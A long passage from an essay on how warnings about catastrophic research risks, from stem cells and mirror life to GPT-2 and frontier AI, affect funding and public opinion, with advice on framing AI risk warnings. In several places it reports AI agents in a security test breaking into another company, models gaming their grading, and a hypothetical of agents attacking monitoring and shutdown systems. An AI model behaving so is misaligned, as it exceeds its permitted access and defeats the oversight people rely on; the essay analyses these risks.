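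The two results conflict less than they appear to. Vakili and colleagues also noticed an early lag, but they found only 42 papers from the first five years after the 1998 breakthrough, so the worst period hardly affects their total for the decade. Both studies suggest that the policy, or the uncertainty around it, did temporary damage. The later study also found that the research became concentrated in states that paid for it, with California alone producing 30% of American papers.

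Restrictions on the research itself may do more lasting harm than restrictions on one source of money. The later study also looked at countries with stricter policies, such as Germany and Italy, many of which made some of the research illegal. These countries produced 28% of papers on other stem cells but only 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells. Public opposition may explain part of this gap, since public support for the work was probably already weaker in countries with strict laws.

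Safety rules can also make research more expensive without reducing the number of papers. *Pathogen Security* describes a study by Dias and colleagues that compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the United States tightened its security rules for dangerous pathogens. Funding and the number of papers both rose after the September 2001 attacks. But the number of papers per million dollars fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola. It also fell from 26 to 17 for a bacterium the rules didn't cover, so the rules can't explain the whole change.

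The stem-cell scientists recovered because they disagreed with the rule and had other ways to pay for their work. Mirror-life researchers mostly agree with the restrictions, so they have no reason to look for ways around them. Many gain-of-function researchers do disagree, but the 2026 policy's rules on foreign and privately funded work leave them fewer options, so they would probably take longer to recover. The stem-cell study also suggests that waiting for rules can do as much damage as the rules themselves, which is a bad sign for the projects NIH suspended in 2025.

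The effect of the six warnings would be very hard to measure in the same way, because the method requires a sudden, unexpected event that affects one line of research but not a similar one. Drexler's warning, for example, took years to become famous, and there is no obvious field to compare with molecular manufacturing that had the same technical problems but no grey goo scenario.

### The cases nobody remembers

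Six cases are too few to test six explanations properly. If someone filled in a row of the second table by tossing a coin for each case, the row would match the funding outcome in at least five of the six cases about 11% of the time. With six such rows, there is about an even chance that at least one would match that well.

The cases also influenced each other. Asilomar shaped the later debates about gain-of-function research and mirror life, and Wilczek took part in the debates about both colliders and AI. The six cases therefore provide less evidence than six unrelated ones would.

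A worse problem is that people remember these cases because something came of them. AI Impacts had this problem when it looked for early efforts to prevent a new kind of danger that most respected scientists were not worried about. It listed four examples, all about nuclear weapons: three involved Leó Szilárd, and the other was *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells. Almost nobody would know about Szilárd's secret patent if the bomb had turned out to be impossible. AI Impacts wanted to know whether successful efforts are rare because people seldom try or because they usually fail, but it can't tell from a list of remembered cases.

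The six cases probably exaggerate the effect of a typical warning, because there are probably many others that had no effect on anyone's funding or reputation. Mirror life was nearly one of them. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that synthetic biologists didn't seriously consider the 1992 warning or a 2010 article in *Wired*, which noted that a mirror microbe able to live on sunlight could wipe out life as we know it. If the subject had not come up again, a list like this one would leave it out.

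Some successful warnings must be missing too. Other scientists may have dropped dangerous experiments after private conversations with colleagues, as Berg did in 1971, but never told the public. Nobody knows how common this is.

Research lines that failed without anyone warning of catastrophe would also be useful for comparison. In *Narratives for Nanotech*, Toumey describes cold fusion, which caused great excitement in the late 1980s as a supposed way to get almost unlimited energy from a simple tabletop device. As far as Toumey knew, nobody opposed it as dangerous. Other scientists doubted that it worked, and a few careers ended when the claims were discredited. Molecular manufacturing may have lost its standing in much the same way.

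Toumey was sceptical of general laws about how people receive new technologies, because he could usually find an equally true statement of the opposite. For example, new technologies start out as luxuries for the rich, but mass production soon makes them cheap. He thought comparisons with the past were unavoidably selective but still useful if the author admits this and says which features matter. His own comparison shows how hard it is to identify those features. He compared nanotechnology with recombinant DNA because both had attracted extravagant claims. He warned that the public reaction could be at least as ugly as the one in Cambridge if scientists also showed contempt for public safety, but no such outcry followed.

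### Judging a warning that worked

A warning that prevents a disaster looks like a false alarm afterwards. People who listen to it see only the cost of the precautions.

What happened when precautions ended or did not apply sometimes shows whether they had prevented a catastrophe. Recombinant DNA research caused no catastrophe after NIH relaxed its rules, and the colliders ran for years without producing anything that destroyed the Earth, so precautions can't explain either good result.

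Mirror life may never get such a test if everyone obeys the warning. It is uncertain how fully scientists have obeyed it. Contributors to Think Global Health wrote that they knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of creating mirror life. But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) noted in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that some laboratories had stated the goal of building a mirror cell. Those laboratories may since have given up that goal.

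It is also easy to judge a warning too soon. *Technology Speed Limits*, an economics paper from June 2026, describes the 2023 call for an AI pause as premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had "not caused significant harm" and building them had taught people a lot. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was far from a catastrophe and doesn't prove that a pause in 2023 would have been wise, but it weakens the claim that nothing serious had gone wrong.

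The same paper offers a better way to judge such a request. In its model, people can learn about a technology by developing it, which may do irreversible harm, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. Holding back now preserves the option to stop later if the technology proves too dangerous. Whether a pause was sensible therefore depends on what people gave up by pausing and what they could have expected to learn, as well as on whether a disaster followed.

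A warning about an unlikely disaster will usually look like a false alarm, even when the danger is real. If six independent dangers each had a 5% chance of causing a disaster, there would be about a 74% chance that none of them did. The lack of a proven catastrophe in these six cases is therefore quite weak evidence that the warnings were foolish. The few cases where scientists could test the danger directly provide better evidence.

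## How AI researchers can frame and time their warnings

The six warnings differed in so many ways that it is hard to learn much from them alone about how wording matters. Experiments are better for this because researchers can give similar people different messages and compare their reactions. But most participants are members of the public who answer questions minutes after reading, while a field's funding and standing depend on what colleagues, funders and lawmakers do over years.

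### Frightening people and mentioning extinction

Frightening messages usually persuade people a little. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) combined experiments, mostly about health, on 248 groups totaling about 27,000 people. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw the more frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which such messages backfired. But very frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones, at least in the 21 groups that allowed the comparison. A researcher who warns about AI probably gains little from describing the disaster in lurid detail.

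*Nature*'s 2023 editorial raised a different worry, that talk of an AI doomsday draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines, with short introductions, about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the headlines shown to each group would differ in content but not in style.

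The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who saw them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses, and the third and largest experiment found no such drop. These results are good evidence that individual readers can worry about both catastrophe and present harms. But newspapers and parliamentary committees have limited time, so one subject could still crowd out the other there.

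Warning about extinction may be a poor way to get the public to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which would be most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst. The researchers work for advocacy, campaign and policy groups. Their method ranks messages against each other, so a message ranked last may still have some effect.

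They partly blame a tendency to become defensive when reminded of death. Another of their explanations, that people engage less with dangers far from their own experience, seems more plausible. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions from the defensiveness theory and found no support for them.

### Images and mechanisms

A warning can give people an image of the disaster or explain how it would happen. Drexler decided in 2004 that his catchy image, "grey goo", had been a mistake. AI researchers have inherited an equally catchy image, the killer robot, from films.

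Describing AI in human terms seems to affect public opinion less than critics fear. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 Americans articles about AI in two versions. One version described how language models "think" and make decisions, for example, while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to most of the opinions they measured.

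Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterwards they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe. The result for fear of losing control was inconclusive. This part had no control group, and the questions about testing were different before and after reading, so the size of the change is uncertain. But it suggests that these warnings may reduce people's confidence in safety testing, even though most people who give them want more of it.

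None of this evidence directly compares an image with a mechanism. The best evidence for explaining a mechanism comes from mirror life, where specialists could check each step of the argument and some changed their own plans. An image gives specialists nothing to check, but it may do little harm if it accompanies a real event. The research firm Engagious reports in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) that focus groups brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* after hearing about the Hugging Face break-in, but still took the danger more seriously than earlier groups had.

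### Accident or misuse

In Trippenbach and colleagues' test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, especially among Trump voters and the oldest people. Researchers might therefore be tempted to talk about terrorists rather than AI systems that escape control.

Misuse and accidents call for different remedies. A government that fears enemies will misuse AI may reasonably try to build it first and guard it well, but building it faster makes things worse if the developers themselves might lose control. Engagious found conservatives more worried than liberals that China would get advanced chips, and some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, so a warning about misuse doesn't have to encourage a race. But a researcher who mainly fears an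 accident should say so, even if a warning about misuse would be more persuasive.

### Putting a number on the danger

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey that asked researchers for the probability of extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that many of the questions took the viewpoint of people who already believed in the danger. He has a point about surveys, because naming an outcome in a question can make it seem more likely. When researchers volunteer a number instead, the problem is that nobody can check it against a record of similar events.

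Weather forecasters have a track record, and stating probabilities seems to help them. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. People followed the advice they were given more often, and made better decisions, when the forecast included a probability of freezing.

Even a rough number can reveal a disagreement that a word like "low" would hide. Price recalls that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions and two ended in disaster, so the engineers were roughly right. A range with an explanation of where it comes from is probably the best that AI researchers can offer for now.

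### Fear, hope and benefits

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment on tone that Johanna Roniger ran for a master's degree at Oxford. Roniger gave 1,200 Americans either no article or one of three articles on catastrophic AI risk. One dwelt on the danger, another on promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
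| Belief that the risk is high | The frightening article raised it most |
| Support for a six-month pause | The frightening article raised it most |
| Support for a federal regulator | All three raised it, the hopeful one slightly more, but the articles did not differ significantly |
| Credibility of the article | Lower for the frightening article |

The best tone may therefore depend on what the researcher wants to achieve. But Roniger used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the articles could explain the results. She also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

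Her hopeful article was about solutions rather than AI's benefits. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) told some of 2,142 Americans how AI could help the environment and others how it could harm it. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive message raised people's rating of AI's environmental effect by about 21 points, and the negative message lowered it by about 29. The negative message also made people gloomier about AI's effect on humanity and somewhat more supportive of regulating AI companies.

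Nobody in that experiment saw both messages, so it doesn't show what happens when a warning also mentions benefits. Exaggerating the benefits seems to be a bad idea. People in Engagious's focus groups did not believe many of the miraculous claims in a script written to sound optimistic about AI. Cobb's surveys likewise gave nanotechnologists little reason to hide ordinary risks. A researcher who believes in both the benefits and the danger can mention both, but shouldn't add promises just to soften the warning.

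### A general alarm or a specific request

A frightening message is more persuasive when it also assures people that they can act or that acting will help. In the experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues reviewed, the average effect was 0.43 with that assurance and 0.21 without it. Messages that asked people to do something once, such as get vaccinated, also had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those that asked for repeated effort. These comparisons are between different experiments, so other differences between the messages may explain part of each gap.

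For *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) reviewed only experiments that varied both the threat and people's confidence that they could deal with it, and that measured what people did. Just six studies qualified. In these, a threat changed behaviour only when people were confident that they could act effectively. The two reviews disagree about whether fear works without such confidence, but both suggest that a warning should include something useful people can do.

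For AI, the useful action is usually a policy. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* describes a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters in which 86%, including 83% of Republicans, wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Support for government oversight ranged from 59% to 78%, depending on how the pollsters described it. Actual support is probably lower, because the institute campaigns for stricter rules and people tend to agree with statements in polls. But the focus groups also suggested support for particular measures. Conservatives who distrusted "more regulation" were more open to specific requirements, such as making companies report dangerous incidents, and participants in the first round supported the measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

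A researcher may be able to win support for a precaution without first convincing everyone of the worst case. Berg's committee similarly asked for a pause on two kinds of experiment while its members still disagreed about the danger.

### Who speaks

Scientists may have less special influence over the public than they think. Brodeur and colleagues attributed their messages to either a scientist or a journalist, and the choice affected only one of many outcomes, people's interest in an AI-enabled fridge. In the first round of focus groups, liberals found warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

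The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI safety groups were turning to online video makers to spread their warnings, after donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take AI risk seriously. The videos on the campaign group ControlAI's own YouTube channel had received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a video maker got 1.6 million views, though view counts don't show whether the videos persuaded anyone.

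Colleagues probably care more about who is speaking. Biologists stopped their experiments when Berg, a colleague, asked them to, but many virologists dismissed epidemiologists who asked for much the same. Arguments alone may not change their minds much. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), reading texts on AI safety barely changed AI experts' views. A researcher's willingness to stop some of their own work is evidence of concern that a text can't provide.

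### Before, at or after the first demonstration

According to the Collingridge dilemma, an early warning is easy to act on but hard to prove. Early warnings seem to work best when the people who hear them can do something at once, as the mirror-life researchers and their funders could. An AI researcher who warned in 2010 about machines far beyond any that existed could ask only for more research.

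OpenAI warned about GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text in fluent paragraphs, when it first demonstrated the model in February 2019. The company said in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* that it would release only a much smaller version for now, because people might use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. Journalists turned this into a story about an AI too dangerous to release. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and they couldn't test the full model.

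OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. By then two young computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had built a model of the same size with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI said in *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The full model caused no obvious major harm afterwards, so the danger from GPT-2 itself was probably small.

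Withholding the full GPT-2 model was still a fairly sensible precaution. Other researchers had to wait nine months for it, but OpenAI could reverse the decision at any time, and the delay gave outside groups time to study how people might misuse the model. The embarrassment came mostly from the gap between OpenAI's cautious wording and the headlines. The warning did not scare off investors, since Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in July 2019, though nothing suggests that it attracted the money.

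Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026 that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Few people could call the danger imaginary this time, because AI agents had already broken into a real company. Anthropic also tied its pause to a safety improvement, which is better than setting a date because a date can arrive before anyone has solved the problem. But outsiders need to be able to check the filters, or the company alone decides when they are good enough.

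A real incident can make a warning much more persuasive. After the first focus groups, Engagious replaced the chief executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants in the second round had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious says the change had a sizable effect, but it also rewrote other parts of the script, and the groups were small.

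Waiting for an incident would be a very bad plan for a danger that might leave no survivors to learn from it. Anger after an incident can also lead to much broader rules than the evidence supports, as happened with gain-of-function research after Covid-19. Researchers can prepare by publishing narrow definitions and workable requests early, so that lawmakers have a better option when an incident happens.

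### False alarms and dated forecasts

People can stop listening after too many false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared American tornadoes in areas where forecasters had given more or fewer false warnings. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. Other researchers have found weaker effects. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Dow and Cutter surveyed people on the Carolina coast after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether they evacuated. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, slightly lowering the false-alarm rate did not significantly change whether people followed the advice.

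Tornadoes and hurricanes happen every year, so people can learn how reliable the forecasters are. Warnings about an AI takeover have no such track record, so the public may instead judge them by what other AI researchers predicted, including some who disagreed with the researcher giving the warning.

The problem is more acute when a warning includes a date. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI models on people's judgements, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, November 2026). Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

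If there is no takeover by the end of 2029, many people will say he was wrong. Whether that is fair depends on what probability he meant by "high". Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a forecaster is right and a 50% chance that the true risk is only 1%. The table shows how confident the listener should still be in the forecaster after three years without a takeover.

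| Forecast risk over three years | Confidence before | Confidence after three quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 48% |
| 40% | 50% | 38% |
| 90% | 50% | 9% |

Three years without the predicted event would be almost no evidence against a 10% forecast but strong evidence against a 90% one. Christiano's earlier post, *My views on "doom"* (2023), put the overall probability of an AI takeover at 22%. Giving a number for his three-year forecast too would protect him from unfair criticism while allowing fair criticism.

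He could also say what he expects to see before a takeover. For example, if models are learning to game their grading, researchers should find more of it as training continues, unless someone fixes the problem. People could then judge his reasoning well before 2029. The date is useful too, because lawmakers can see from it that a law taking effect in 2031 would be too late. Leaving it out just to avoid embarrassment would withhold information they need.

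### Lessons other people have drawn

Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley, who study how societies handle new technologies, drew lessons for AI from nanotechnology in an article for The Conversation. They credit nanotechnology's success partly to early discussions with a wide range of people, many of them non-experts. They think AI policy has relied too heavily on company heads and technical specialists.

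Their advice is sensible, and the example of the Cambridge review board on recombinant DNA supports it. But Maynard helped to run the American work on nanotechnology's risks, and it is hard to know how much the discussions achieved. Most of the public barely noticed the subject, and the discussions did not persuade everyone who did. He and Dudley mention public protests and a bombing campaign by environmental extremists.

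Grace's lessons from Asilomar are more guarded. According to the summary published by MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, the conference apparently improved general laboratory safety and plausibly prevented regulation. Whether preventing regulation was good for society depends on whether this research was better off without it. AI researchers who cite Asilomar as a success should therefore say what they count as success, since many of them want laws, which Berg was trying to avoid.

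James Lewis of CSIS wants fewer warnings. He lists past panics over disasters that never happened, including a 1964 prediction of an age of famine, and argues that exaggerated fear leads to rules that hold back economies and hurt poorer people most. Bad rules do cause harm, as when tuberculosis researchers lost their funding in 2025. But a list of failed predictions can't show how often warnings fail, because it leaves out the ones that came true.

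One of Lewis's examples is also weaker than it looks. He counts a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions as wrong, on the grounds that Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. That is roughly the number of officially reported deaths, but the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. The forecast may have been too high, but a government that had prepared for it would have been much better off.

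In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to change society greatly, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence. A researcher who shares Christiano's fears might find this far too slow, since resilience won't help much against a takeover in three years. But stronger hospitals and better computer security would be useful whichever forecast is right, so people who disagree could still join in asking for them.

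### Whether to speak more quietly

Some of these arguments suggest that researchers should raise their worries privately and spare the field a public dispute. This can work when a few people control the danger. For example, Pollack's telephone call to Berg in 1971 helped stop an experiment without any publicity.

Specific, timely warnings from experts can still fail. Price gives the example of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger*. Six months before the launch in January 1986, he warned his managers in a memo that the rubber seals might fail and kill people. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Their managers agreed at first, then overruled them when NASA officials objected. The shuttle exploded and all seven crew members died. The engineers were the leading experts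 on the seals, but the people they warned had a launch schedule to keep.

AI researchers are in a similar position when only they and their employers know about a danger. If they stay silent, funders may also keep paying for dangerous work, as they might have done with mirror bacteria if the researchers had quietly changed subjects. Silence doesn't reliably protect a field's reputation either, because if someone else reveals the danger, the public may reasonably ask what the experts knew.

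Price draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that scientists, like everyone else, must consider what happens if they are wrong. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing one is so serious. A criminal court accepts that some guilty people will go free, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. By the same reasoning, a researcher can ask for a few extra tests on fairly thin evidence, because a false alarm would do little harm, but needs much more evidence to ask for a ban on a whole field.

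On this view, researchers have a duty to warn even if doing so could hurt their field's reputation, because silence would benefit them while people outside the field bore the risk. Reputation still matters in practice, since a discredited field may lose the people best able to make it safe. Researchers therefore have good reason to check their argument with critics first and keep their request narrow. The risk that some details could help an attacker is a better reason for secrecy than embarrassment, but a researcher can usually leave those details out and still explain what people should do.

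### One warning, rewritten

Here is a warning of a familiar kind: "Advanced AI could soon escape human control and threaten the survival of humanity." A group of researchers could replace it with something like this:

Companies train AI agents by rewarding high scores. In July 2026, about 700 agents in an OpenAI security test joined an attack on another company, apparently to learn how the test worked. More capable agents could attack the systems that people use to monitor them and shut them down. We think there is about a 10% chance, based on judgement rather than measurement, that such an attack will cause serious damage outside an AI company by the end of 2029. No company should test such agents on a network connected to the internet until outside evaluators have confirmed that the company can stop all of them within a minute. We would lower our estimate if two years of outside tests found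 no agents trying to get around their limits.

The 10% figure is invented for the example, but the incident is real. Readers can look it up, dispute the inference from that attack to the next, and see what would change the researchers' minds. A lawmaker who thinks the true figure is 1% might still support the test, and three years without another attack would do little damage to the researchers' credibility.

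The new version also has drawbacks. It is nearly ten times as long, so newspapers would probably quote only the 10% figure. It leaves out other ways AI could cause a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and readers might assume those dangers are minor. Fewer people would sign it. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the one-sentence statement of 2023, but they might well refuse to sign a demand that they change how they test their products.

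A warning that makes one specific request would go out of date quickly. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it can already stop a job's output within 35 seconds. A company might soon satisfy the request and still be dangerous for some other reason. The researchers would then have to publish a new warning and explain why the first one had not been enough.
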